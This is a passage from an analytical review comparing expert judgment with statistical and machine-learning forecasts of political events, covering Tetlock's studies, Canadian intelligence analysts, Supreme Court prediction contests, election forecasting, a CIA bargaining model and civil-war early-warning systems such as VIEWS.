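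*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compares Tetlock's experts with Canadian intelligence analysts. It reports that Tetlock's best forecasters explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes. This measure divides the discrimination part of the Brier score by the difficulty of the questions, so the chimpanzee gets 0% and a clairvoyant gets 100%. The forecaster in Kolassa's 64 invented forecasts would get 24%. The analysts' typical calibration error was 12.7 percentage points, 25% smaller than the error in Tetlock's study, which must therefore have been about 17 points.

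The distributed lag models' lead probably does not extend to every kind of question, because such models need a series of numbers to work from. Bayesian Investor, in a review of Tetlock's book, could easily guess how he got such a series for inflation but not for the end of apartheid. The models' widest margin over the experts therefore most likely comes from quantities that governments measure regularly, such as growth and inflation, and is little evidence of how well they would forecast coups or invasions.

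The models used past statistics that the experts could in principle have looked up. But a researcher who fits a model afterwards can unintentionally give it an advantage, because statistical offices revise their figures. The growth rate in today's database may differ from the one an expert could have found in 1990. A strict comparison would use only the figures available on the day the expert answered.

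### Forecasters who worked more like a formula

Tetlock found one trait that did separate better experts from worse ones. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he used "hedgehogs" for experts who applied one big idea to everything and "foxes" for those who combined many small, sometimes conflicting ideas. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination.

Foxes tended to weigh conflicting considerations against each other, roughly as a weighted average does, while hedgehogs predicted change too often, according to LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, given the odds they had stated earlier, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. The formal models still outperformed the foxes.

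Foxes could also be less consistent than hedgehogs. In one exercise, Tetlock asked experts for the probability of each of many detailed scenarios in which Canada did or did not break up. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the total averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 among the foxes. After the foxes adjusted their probabilities to add up to 1, their forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'. A formula that assigns probabilities to a full set of outcomes keeps their total at 1.

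The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. The hedgehogs' errors were extreme but in different directions, so they partly cancelled out when averaged.

### Whether the test was fair

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, on Bet On It, that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for a chimpanzee guessing at random. Tetlock avoided questions that experts would find "dumb". In *Tackling Tetlock*, also on Bet On It, Caplan points out that these are the questions on which experts agree, so the study shows overconfidence only about matters that experts dispute. Tetlock also divided the possible answers into sensible ranges, which kept the chimpanzee from betting on absurd ones.

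The choice of questions can greatly affect a forecaster's score. On Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, giving each of three outcomes a one-in-three chance always scores 0.67. Suppose the true chances are 40%, 30% and 30%. A forecaster who knows them exactly can expect a score of 0.66, which is hardly better. If the true chances are 90%, 5% and 5%, the same forecaster can expect 0.185.

The experts' narrow win over chance could therefore mean that they knew little or that the events were largely unpredictable. The distributed lag models did much better than chance on the questions they covered, so unpredictability does not explain the experts' results on those questions. Caplan's objection is strong against the claim that experts do no better than chance, but weaker against the claim that models beat experts, because a model would also have got most of the easy questions right.

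Collins objects instead that the experts were filling in a survey with nothing at stake, not even public embarrassment if they were wrong. They were also unlikely to build a model for each question, whereas an economist at a central bank would already have had one. In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) adds that Tetlock chose people for their knowledge of facts rather than of forecasting methods, and thinks it unsurprising that they forecast badly. He builds forecasting models himself, but he also warns that statistical models do poorly when the future breaks with past patterns. He expects such breaks especially when leaders face high stakes, which is when a ministry most wants a forecast.

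Tetlock tested several of the experts' excuses by changing how he scored their predictions. Many hedgehogs claimed they had nearly been right, or had made "the right mistake" because it was safer to warn of a danger that never came than to miss a real one. No adjustment closed the gap between the hedgehogs and the foxes. Almost none of the experts made the same allowance for opponents whose predictions had nearly come true. Some hedgehogs said long-run trends would prove them right, but their ideologies differed so much that only a few of them could be right about any trend.

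These replies defend the finding about foxes and hedgehogs, but they do not show whether experts with more time and more at stake would have done better against the models.

### Intelligence analysts with something at stake

Mandel and Barnes studied 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa Division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. The analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and often consulted other experts, so each forecast was partly the work of a group. Between March 2005 and December 2011, they attached probabilities to the forecasts in their internal drafts, though the finished reports did not include the numbers. Two experts from outside the division judged whether each event had happened.

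For the 1,514 forecasts in the main analysis, the results were much better than Tetlock's:

- In 94% of cases, the analysts had put the probability on the right side of 50%.
- The average Brier score was 0.074. Always forecasting the overall base rate would have scored 0.240.
- The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes.
- Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, so experience helped.

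The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder and more important questions. Events they forecast at 75% happened more than 75% of the time, and events they forecast at 25% happened less than 25% of the time. Mandel and Barnes corrected this with a fixed rule that moved probabilities towards the extremes, for example from 75% to 90%. The rule cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 points to 4.6. However, they chose the rule using the same forecasts they tested it on, and they advise other agencies to study their own records before copying it.

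The Canadian analysts and Tetlock's experts answered different questions, so the gap between 76% and 20% doesn't show that the analysts were nearly four times as good. Tetlock wrote his questions to be difficult, while the analysts wrote their own forecasts as statements in reports for policymakers. About 16% of the analysts' forecasts were worded too vaguely to be given a number, and about 20% of the rest had no clear outcome. These forecasts are close to the reserved judgments that Grove and Meehl ruled out, though they seem to have given the analysts only a modest advantage. When Mandel and Barnes counted the unclear outcomes as partly right or unknown, the Brier score rose to 0.090, and when they scored the vague forecasts as 50%, it was 0.097.

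The larger gap is the lack of a rival model. Mandel and Barnes print two sample forecasts. One gives a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The other is almost certain that distrust would prevent a country and an armed group from building a stronger alliance. Both predict no change. A rule that always predicts no change would have made the same predictions without any analysis, but nobody has scored that rule on the 1,514 forecasts. The base-rate score of 0.240 is a poor substitute because it comes from giving every statement the same probability, whatever its subject.

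In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes later examined 3,622 more forecasts. They could score 2,013 of these after translating words such as "likely" into numbers. Calibration and discrimination were again very good. The study found no support for the idea that the topics were easy, and the forecasts that the reports singled out as key judgments were as accurate as the others, so trivial statements are less likely to explain the good scores. These results do not show how a model would have done on the same questions.

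### Forecasts 25 years ahead

The main forecasts in Tetlock's 2005 book covered one, three or five years. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues point out that the book had no data on whether forecasting beyond five years was futile. Tetlock disagrees with Daniel Kahneman, who wrote in his introduction to Tetlock's *How to Win at Forecasting* that the 2005 book had shown accurate long-term political forecasting to be more or less impossible.

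But Tetlock had also asked a few participants to forecast much further ahead, and in 2022 he could finally score those forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 he asked how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked the same about 40 possible border changes, including secessions. Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Forecasters counted as experts on a subject if they had made it a large part of their careers or had written on it. The others were well-educated generalists, many of them experts in something else.

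These are the average Brier scores:

| Topic and horizon | Always "no change" | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
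| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Expertise helped in forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, at both 10 and 25 years. When a country became a nuclear power within 25 years, experts had given it a 72% chance on average and non-experts 52%. When a country did not, the averages were 9% and 13%. The experts were also less prone to false alarms, as 23% of their forecasts above 50% proved wrong, compared with 45% for non-experts.

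Expertise did not improve forecasts of border changes. Both groups beat the simple rules, though they underestimated how often borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues think expertise most likely helped with nuclear weapons but not borders because the engineering needed for a bomb follows known principles, while what makes a state break up is less well understood. Time pressure cannot explain the difference, since every forecaster had to judge about one country a minute.

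The base-rate rule in the table had an unfair advantage because it was based on how often the events later happened, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. But it also had a severe handicap, because it gave every country the same probability. Sweden got the same 12% chance as Pakistan of going nuclear within 25 years. Any informed person can improve on that, and a model that distinguished between countries would have been much harder to beat.

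Tetlock and colleagues sketch such a model. It would use the answers to four questions about each country, namely whether it has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, strikes or aid could induce it to stop. Yes to the first two and no to the last two would mean high risk. They suggest that this might be enough to reproduce the experts' forecasts, much as Goldberg's models reproduced his clinicians' judgments. If so, the experts' contribution was to know which questions to ask. One of the experts wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan held nuclear tests the following year, and North Korea held its first in 2006.

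A formula might also have helped with the longer horizons. Someone who sees a 10% chance of an event in each five-year period should see a 41% chance over 25 years, because the chance of avoiding it in all five periods is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their numbers too little as the horizon grew. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula. The formula assumes that the risk stays constant, which may be wrong for a country in crisis.

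The evidence for the nuclear experts' skill is thin. All the positive cases come from just three countries that changed status, two of which Tetlock asked about in both years. Only 15 people counted as nuclear experts. About 65% of answers were zero, partly because the scale had no step between 0 and 10% and Tetlock told forecasters to round down. He and his colleagues admit that they chose slow-moving topics to give long-range forecasting a fair chance.

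### Only one run of history

Tetlock and colleagues tested how much the scores depended on luck by rescoring the forecasts as if events had turned out differently. The experts' lead over the non-experts would have grown slightly if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022. The border experts would still have been no better than the others if Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had seceded.

On nuclear war, the nuclear experts did score better than the non-experts. In 1997 the experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the non-experts put it at 13%. No one did. If someone had, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the non-experts.

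The peaceful decade is also very weak evidence that the experts were right. A decade without war had a 95% chance if the experts' figure of 5% was correct and an 87% chance if the true figure was 13%, so the outcome was only about 1.1 times as likely under the experts' figure. When an event is this rare, a single outcome can give one forecaster a better score than another but is little evidence of whose probability was closer to the truth.

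## Direct contests over court rulings, elections and government decisions

People and a formal method have seldom forecast the same political decisions. The Canadian analysts were not compared with a model, and the distributed lag models in Tetlock's study probably covered only some of his questions. The cleanest comparison involved the US Supreme Court. For every case argued in the term that began in October 2002, two political scientists and two law professors collected forecasts from a statistical model and from legal experts, and posted both on a website before oral argument.

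### The Supreme Court's 2002 term

Most cases reach the Court on appeal, so the main question is whether the justices will affirm the lower court's ruling or reverse it. Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), who ran the contest, describe it in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*. Their model used six facts about each case, all available before the hearing:

- the region, or "circuit", that the case came from
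- the area of law, such as civil rights or economic activity
- the type of party appealing, such as an employer or the federal government
- the type of party on the other side
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the party appealing argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

The same nine justices had sat together since 1994 and decided 628 cases, from which the researchers built 11 classification trees. A classification tree is a short series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a forecast. Two trees checked whether the case looked like a unanimous liberal or a unanimous conservative decision. If they gave no clear answer, the other nine, one for each justice, forecast the votes. Some predicted votes were inputs for others. For example, the forecasts for Justices Rehnquist, Kennedy and Thomas depended largely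 on the vote predicted for Justice Scalia.

The tree for Sandra Day O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote, began with the direction of the lower court's ruling. If the ruling was liberal, the tree predicted that she would vote to reverse, regardless of the other facts. In 2003 the Court decided two challenges to the use of race in admissions at the University of Michigan, one against the law school and one against the undergraduate college. The cases were identical on the six facts the model used, so it predicted a vote to reverse in both. The prediction was right for the college but wrong for the law school, because O'Connor accepted the law school's individual review of each applicant but not the college's automatic points for race.

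The 83 experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had worked as clerks to Supreme Court justices. Each forecast one or more cases in their own specialty and could use any information they liked. Experts on the same case did not confer. These are the results:

| Forecast | Model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Case outcomes | 75.0% right (51 of 68) | 59.1% right (101 of 171) |
| Individual justices' votes | 66.7% right (400 of 600) | 67.9% right (1,015 of 1,494) |

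The experts could be slightly better than the model at predicting votes and much worse at predicting outcomes because one vote can decide a case. In a 5–4 case with O'Connor in the majority, a forecaster who gets only her vote wrong has predicted 89% of the votes but missed the result. The experts predicted O'Connor's votes least accurately. They did best with the most liberal and most conservative justices, while the model did much better than they did with O'Connor, Kennedy and Rehnquist.

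The gap narrows when the experts on each case vote among themselves, though most cases had only two or three experts. The majority was right in 40 cases and wrong in 21, or 65.6% correct, and in the other seven cases the two experts disagreed. If a third expert had broken each tie with the experts' usual accuracy, a gap at least as large as the remaining one would arise by chance about one time in four.

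The Court mostly takes cases to correct a ruling, and *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) found that it had reversed in 63% of cases over 35 recent terms. If 2002 was typical, predicting "reverse" every time would have been right in about 43 of the 68 cases, more than the average expert but eight fewer than the model.

Because of a bug in the code, the forecasts first posted on the website did not match the trees' predictions, and Martin and colleagues scored the corrected forecasts. This weakens the contest somewhat, but the bug affected only the step from the trees to the forecasts, so correcting it left little room for hindsight.

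The experts clearly did better than the model on "judicial power" cases, which mostly depended on narrow questions of procedure, though there were only eight of them. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, the question was whether the wording of a statute stopped an employer from moving a worker's lawsuit from state to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted a 9–0 decision to affirm, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. In *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project*, the longer report on the same contest, Ruger and colleagues (2004) write that the model did particularly well on economic cases.

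Afterwards the researchers asked the experts what had influenced them. Large majorities dismissed three of the model's six facts as unimportant: the circuit (64%), the party appealing (69%) and the party on the other side (76%). Most said they had considered the justices' policy preferences, so they were not relying on the law alone. Martin and colleagues suggest that the experts leaned on a few leading cases, as lawyers learn to do, while the model gave all 628 cases equal weight.

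### Later forecasts of the Court

The 2002 trees worked only for those nine justices, and the bench changed in 2005. To build a model that would still work when justices changed, Katz and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many trees, each fitted to a random part of the data. They forecast every term from 1816 to 2015 using only data from earlier terms. The model got 70.2% of about 28,000 outcomes right and 71.9% of the votes. Guessing whichever result had been more common over the previous ten terms would have got 67.5% and 66.2%, so the model's lead on outcomes was less than three points. That lead shrank under John Roberts, who became chief justice in 2005.

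Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2011), in *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes*, predicted one justice's vote from the votes of the others. Their model is impressive but can't be used to forecast rulings, because nobody knows the other justices' votes before the decision.

Human predictions have also improved. In 2009 Josh Blackman, a law professor, started FantasySCOTUS, an online game in which anyone can predict the justices' votes. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, analysed predictions from 7,284 players on 425 cases. The majority of players was right 66.4% of the time, hardly better than the 64.6% for always predicting "reverse". The crowd became much more accurate when the researchers counted only players with good records. They tested 277,201 ways of choosing and weighting players, and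 the best got 80.8% of cases right. It used the 22 most accurate players who had already predicted at least five cases and gave the most weight to the highest-ranked.

That figure overstates the crowd's accuracy because, although each method used only the records available at the time, the researchers picked the best one after seeing how all of them had done. The average method was about 74% accurate, 9.5 points better than always predicting a reversal. The players could also revise their predictions until the day of the decision, months after they had heard the justices question the lawyers. The professors in 2002 had to make theirs before the hearing, so the players' higher scores do not show that they were better forecasters.

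More recent models use the text of case documents. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, further trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on 15 years of Supreme Court decisions, filings and oral arguments. For the term that began in October 2024, which was not in the training data, the model predicted 82% of outcomes and 74% of votes correctly. The leading aggregator of human predictions reported 76% and 80%. As in 2002, the model did better than people on outcomes but worse on votes. The Court now decides 60 or 70 cases a term, so the model's six-point lead on outcomes is about four cases.

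Stiglitz's model predicted judicial power cases very accurately, although the classification trees of 2002 did badly on them. This suggests that the experts' advantage there came from having read the case papers, and that it shrinks once a model can use them too. When Stiglitz trained a version without the oral arguments, accuracy fell a great deal for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor but hardly at all for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett.

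General-purpose language models have had a more mixed record. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025 term. Much of the models' accuracy in predicting votes came from the justices' usual ideological line-up, which can be predicted without legal analysis. The models forecast too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. All four models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

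Scores from different years are hard to compare because the Court changes. Writing in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Blackman says his team's algorithm peaked at about 70% accuracy, while the game's best players reached up to 85%. He also thinks the Court has become easier to predict since the latest appointments, because fewer votes are in doubt. Some of the difference between 75% in 2002 and 82% in 2024 may therefore be due to changes in the Court rather than better models.

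### Presidential elections

Elections seem to suit experts because the results are public and political scientists have studied voters for decades, but US presidential elections happen only every four years, so forecasters get little practice at them. In *Predicting elections*, Graefe (2018) compared three kinds of forecast of the popular vote in the presidential elections from 2004 to 2016.

The experts were 36 people, nearly all American political scientists, who made 452 forecasts between them. Graefe compared each forecast with a plain average of recent polls on the same day. He also averaged five models based on "fundamentals", such as economic growth and how long the president's party had held the White House. These models ignore polls about the candidates, so they estimate how a generic candidate would do in the circumstances. The table shows the average error in the Democratic share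 of the two-party vote:

| Forecast | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 3.2 |
| Typical expert | 1.6 |
| Polling average | 1.5 |
| Polls and expert, averaged | 1.4 |
| Polls, expert and fundamentals, averaged | 1.2 |

The typical expert's error was 7% larger than the polls'. The experts knew something that the polls missed, since 62% of their forecasts departed from the polls in the right direction. But 18% of all forecasts went so far in that direction that they ended up further from the result than the polls, and 38% went in the wrong direction. In total, 56% of the forecasts were less accurate than the polling average, which the experts could have copied.

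The evidence is limited because the 452 forecasts cover only four elections. The experts were more accurate than the polls in 2008, less accurate in 2004, and about as accurate in the other two. Graefe also compared individual experts with averaged polls. Averaging the experts' forecasts would probably have closed some of the gap, though the experts appear to have followed the polls closely and erred in the same direction in all four elections.

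Adding the worst forecast to the average improved it because the fundamentals models often erred in the opposite direction. In 2016 the polls overestimated Hillary Clinton's share by 1.5 points on average, and the typical expert overestimated it by 1.7. The last forecasts from the five fundamentals models ranged from 44.0% to 53.9% and averaged 48.4%, which was 2.7 points too low. Averaging the three errors (1.5, 1.7 and −2.7) leaves an error of about 0.2. In general, when the truth lies between two forecasts, their average beats the better one if the worse one's error is less than three times as large.

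Adding a bad forecast makes an average worse when all the errors are in the same direction. The fundamentals leaned Republican in all four elections from 2004 to 2016. This helped the average in 2004 and 2016, when the polls leaned Democratic. In 2008 and 2012 the polls leaned Republican too, and the three-way average no longer beat both the polls and the typical expert. Polls overestimated the Democrat again in 2020 and, to a lesser extent, in 2024, so a Republican lean would have improved a polling average in those years, though nobody could have been sure of that beforehand.

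Mellers and colleagues describe earlier work by Graefe's team that also supports combining forecasts. In the six elections from 1992 to 2012, an average of experts, polls, models and a betting market was more accurate than any one of the four. Graefe also cites two studies of election forecasts in which methods with better past records did slightly worse later, so a forecaster cannot easily pick the best method and drop the rest.

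All these errors are in forecasts of the national popular vote. In 2016 the typical expert's forecast of Clinton's share was off by less than two percentage points, but she lost the presidency in the Electoral College.

### A bargaining model at the CIA

Forecasters have no polls or similar past cases to use for a question such as how far a foreign government will cut fuel subsidies. In the 1980s, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita built a model for such questions that needs no past cases. The CIA used versions of it under the names Policon and Factions.

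Analysts begin by putting the possible outcomes on a scale. They list everyone who will try to affect the decision, and give each actor a position on the scale, a rating for influence (how much power the actor could bring to bear) and a rating for salience (how much the actor cares about this issue compared with others). Here is an invented example, in which 0 means no subsidy cut and 100 means ending the subsidy at once. Each actor's weight is influence times salience, divided by 100:

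| Actor | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade unions | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Army | 30 | 80 | 20 | 16 |
| President | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Finance ministry | 90 | 60 | 90 | 54 |
| Foreign lenders | 100 | 40 | 60 | 24 |

The simplest forecast is the weighted median, the position at which the running total of the weights passes half. The weights add up to 194, so half is 97. The unions and the army, at the lowest positions, have a combined weight of 66, and adding the president brings the total to 116. The forecast is therefore 50, the president's position, which would win a vote against any alternative if each actor backed the option closer to its own. The full model then simulates bargaining by estimating which actors would gain by pressuring which others, moving the weaker ones towards the stronger, and recalculating until no actor has anything more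 to gain.

The CIA compared Bueno de Mesquita's model with its own analysts on scores of issues before the outcomes were known, and found the model "accurate 90 percent of the time", according to the former CIA analyst Stanley Feder. The Hoover Institution and a magazine profile, *The New Nostradamus*, both quote him. *The New Nostradamus* also cites a study of 21 European Community decisions that put the model's accuracy at 97%. The Carnegie Council introduced Bueno de Mesquita at a 2009 talk with the 90% figure and a list of successful predictions, including the Tiananmen Square massacre and the successor to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. That list is weak evidence because, according to *The New Nostradamus*, he has made more than 2,000 predictions.

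The model's 90% figure comes without a baseline, and the Canadian analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of their forecasts without any model. In an article for the CIA's internal journal, reprinted in a 1995 collection of declassified pieces, Feder wrote that the model and the agency's analysts both often hit the target, but the model hit the bull's-eye twice as often. That precision is useful, since "about half" helps a foreign ministry more than "some cut is likely". But the number of bull's-eyes depends on who decides how close a forecast must be to count as one.

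Critics object that experts supply all the inputs, so the model has no information beyond theirs. Bueno de Mesquita replies in *Judging Judgment*, as he did about Tetlock's experts, that experts know facts but have no reliable way of turning them into predictions. Dawes's judges had much the same weakness. An expert may know where the army stands and how much the unions care, and still misjudge what happens when five such actors bargain at once. The CIA's comparison was in one respect fairer to the experts than most, because the model had no information that they lacked.

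The more serious worry is that experts' forecasts could influence their ratings. A president's salience has to be estimated, and an analyst who expects the president to give way may rate it at 10 instead of 50. In the example, this one change moves the weighted median from 50 to 90, so the model would only reproduce the analyst's hunch. The weighted average moves only from 53 to 54. An agency could check for this influence by having separate analysts rate the actors without telling them what the forecast is for, and then seeing how far the forecast shifts.

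It is also unclear whether the bargaining steps add anything. The political scientist Christopher Achen compared models of European Union decisions in a 2006 book and found that a weighted average of the actors' positions did about as well as much more complex models. Bueno de Mesquita later tested a new version of his model on EU data and reported in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011) that it beat its rivals in most tests. However, he was testing his own model, and a critical input varied in only nine of the cases.

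### Analogies and role play

The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested how well people could predict decisions in eight real but mostly obscure conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between neighbouring countries over river water. Participants read a description of each conflict and chose the most likely decision from a short list. Experts using unaided judgment were right 32% of the time and novices 29%, compared with 28% expected from guessing. More experienced experts did no better than less experienced ones.

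Green and Armstrong then tried structured analogies, which raised the experts' accuracy to 46%. Zellner and colleagues describe the procedure as a way to counter availability bias, the tendency to rely on whichever cases come to mind most easily. An administrator writes a description of the conflict and recruits experts. Each expert lists similar past conflicts, rates their similarity to the current one, and matches each outcome to one of the possible decisions. The administrator, not the expert, then derives the forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of the most similar conflict.

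Forecasting by analogy works like using a base rate without a dataset, with the expert choosing the reference class. Its accuracy depends heavily on the expert's experience. Experts who could think of at least two analogies, and had direct experience of the closest one, were right 60% of the time. Those experts may have been better forecasters to begin with, so the analogies may not explain all of their accuracy.

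Role play did even better, and used no experts. In a 2002 study of six conflicts, Green had participants, most of them students, play the people involved and negotiate until they reached a decision, which became the forecast. These forecasts were right 64% of the time, compared with 37% for game theorists and 28% for people who judged from the description alone. Green's explanation is that people find it very hard to think through several rounds of moves and reactions in their heads, and acting them out removes the need to. The simulated bargaining in Bueno de Mesquita's model serves the same purpose.

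These studies are a poor guide to how specialists perform on their own subject. The experts knew about conflicts in general but had only a short written description of each one, without the information about the case that an analyst covering the country would have. Choosing from a list of decisions also removed much of the difficulty, because the experts didn't have to work out the options themselves. With only six or eight conflicts, one unusual case can shift an average by several points.

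### Past cases, stable actors and inputs

The four contests differ in how much a forecaster can learn from the past:

| Contest | Past cases behind the method | Actors | Who supplies the inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, 2002 | 628 | The same nine people for eight years | Researchers, from court records | Model 75%, experts 59% |
| Presidential elections | Perhaps two dozen for the fundamentals | Millions of voters, new candidates | Pollsters and statistical offices | Polls slightly ahead, combination best |
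| CIA bargaining model | None | Different on every issue | Analysts' ratings | 90% claimed, analysts also good |
| Conflict decisions | A few analogies per expert | Different in every conflict | Experts' memories | Structured analogies 46%, unaided experts 32% |

The model's clearest win over experts was in predicting Supreme Court rulings, where the experts were working in their own specialty. The Court also had the most past cases and the most stable actors, and stability mattered as much as the number of cases. Katz and colleagues used far more cases than the 2002 researchers, but those cases spanned two centuries of changing justices, and their model beat a simple baseline by a much smaller margin.

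There are few past elections to fit a model to, so researchers must choose a handful of variables from many plausible ones. Graefe's five models used between two and seven each. Economic growth appeared in four of the models, and the time the president's party had held office in only three. These differences are one reason two respectable models could be almost ten points apart on the eve of the 2016 election. Pollsters don't depend on past cases in the same way, because they can ask the people who will make the decision. Forecasters trying to predict what a cabinet or a general staff will do lack this advantage, because those groups won't answer a pollster.

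Where there are no records to code, experts have to supply the inputs, so the contest is over whether a fixed rule combines their facts better than experts do themselves. Structured analogies were 14 points better than unaided judgment under those conditions. But such a rule is only as good as the ratings and analogies that go into it. The trees used to predict the Court's rulings could run on facts that any two clerks would have copied from the file in nearly the same way, whereas two analysts asked how much a president cares about fuel subsidies may give very different answers. It is unclear from the published accounts of the CIA's 90% figure how much such differences would have mattered.

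## The track record of models that forecast civil war and political violence

The model that beat the legal experts in 2002 had learned from 628 cases that the same nine justices had decided. Researchers who forecast civil war have far more data but far fewer useful examples. Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which has a row of data for every country in every month since 1990. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that nobody died in fighting that involved a government in 87% of country-months. Many of the other country-months belong to the same long wars. New wars, which a foreign ministry most wants to know about, are a tiny part of the record.

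### From monthly records to a forecast

VIEWS uses a list of violent events compiled by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. The program's researchers work mostly from news reports and record where and when each event happened, who was fighting, and a best estimate of the deaths. They publish provisional records every month and final ones after the year ends. VIEWS adds up the deaths in each country each month, and in Africa and the Middle East it also adds them up for squares of land about 55 kilometres across.

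The first version of VIEWS covered only Africa. It gave the chance of at least one deadly event in each country in each of the next 36 months. In the 2019 article *ViEWS*, Hegre, Allansson and colleagues sort its country-level predictors into five themes, in addition to the share of past months with conflict:

- conflict history, such as how recently the country had seen fighting
- population, including its size, how many people live in cities, and how many young people have been to secondary school
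- the economy, including income per head, oil revenue and growth
- political institutions, including the degree of democracy, recent changes of regime, and the share of the population excluded from power
- protest, which came before the fighting in Syria in 2011 and in Burundi in 2015

To forecast six months ahead, a researcher fits a model to past examples that pair each country's predictors in one month with what happened there six months later. Longer forecasts have to be trained on older predictors, because the outcomes that would be paired with more recent ones aren't known yet. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) forecast December 2018 from data that ended 14 months earlier, in October 2017. Its most recent training examples therefore paired predictors from August 2016 with outcomes from October 2017.

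An invented logistic regression with a single predictor shows how the fitted model turns a row of data into a probability. VIEWS measures how recent the last fighting was with a number that is 1 in a month of fighting and halves with every 12 months of peace. Suppose the fitted score is 6 times that number, minus 4:

| Time since the last fighting | Recency | Score | Chance of fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
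| None (fighting now) | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 12 months | 0.5 | −1 | 27% |
| 24 months | 0.25 | −2.5 | 8% |
| Many decades | 0 | −4 | 2% |

In 2018, VIEWS combined 24 forecasts for each country. To produce them, it fitted each of eight sets of country-level predictors in three ways, one of them a random forest.

The probability of at least one death doesn't distinguish a skirmish from a major war, so a May 2022 technical report presented a model that predicts the number of deaths (ViEWS 2022). But a single number can hide a small risk of many deaths. A 60% chance of two deaths and a 1% chance of 120 deaths both average 1.2 deaths, though only the second should worry an aid agency.

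Newer models therefore forecast a range of death tolls. Mittermaier and colleagues use two models. One estimates the chance that anyone will die in a given square in a given month. The other, fitted only to months with deaths, estimates how many people would die if anyone did. If the first model gives 5%, the forecast is a list of 1,000 possible death tolls, of which 950 are zero and 50 come from the second model. Peace is still the most likely outcome, but the list also shows how many people could die if there is violence.

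### Two American programmes

The best-known early model came from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics that the CIA began funding in 1994. The group tried to forecast which countries would become unstable within two years, and it counted civil wars, genocides and sudden collapses into authoritarian rule as instability. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues reported its global model in a 2010 article. They compared countries where instability had begun with stable countries from the same region and year.

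The task force needed only four facts about each country: its type of government, its infant mortality, whether at least four of its neighbours had internal wars, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. Type of government mattered most. The riskiest countries were partial democracies whose political factions each sought everything for their own side. More complicated models did no better, and the VIEWS team took this as the task force's main lesson.

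The model was over 80% accurate, including in the years 1995 to 2004, which the researchers had held back for testing. But *The Future Is a Moving Target*, a 2020 reassessment by Drew Bowlsby, Erica Chenoweth, Cullen Hendrix and Jonathan Moyer, found that the model performed best in those test years and relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which broke out in autocracies, do not fully explain the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in a model of nonviolent uprisings and in one of armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

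This is a serious problem for applying Meehl's results to politics. The task force's researchers tested their formula on cases it had not seen, as Meehl asked. Such a test guards against overfitting, but the formula can still fail if conditions change afterward.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the second programme, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), in 2007 to forecast crises within and between states for American commanders. Some of its data came from software that read news stories and recorded who had done what to whom. These data could change from week to week, whereas infant mortality hardly changes in a year. ICEWS also combined several kinds of model. The VIEWS team borrowed its idea that the beginning, continuation and end of a conflict need separate models.

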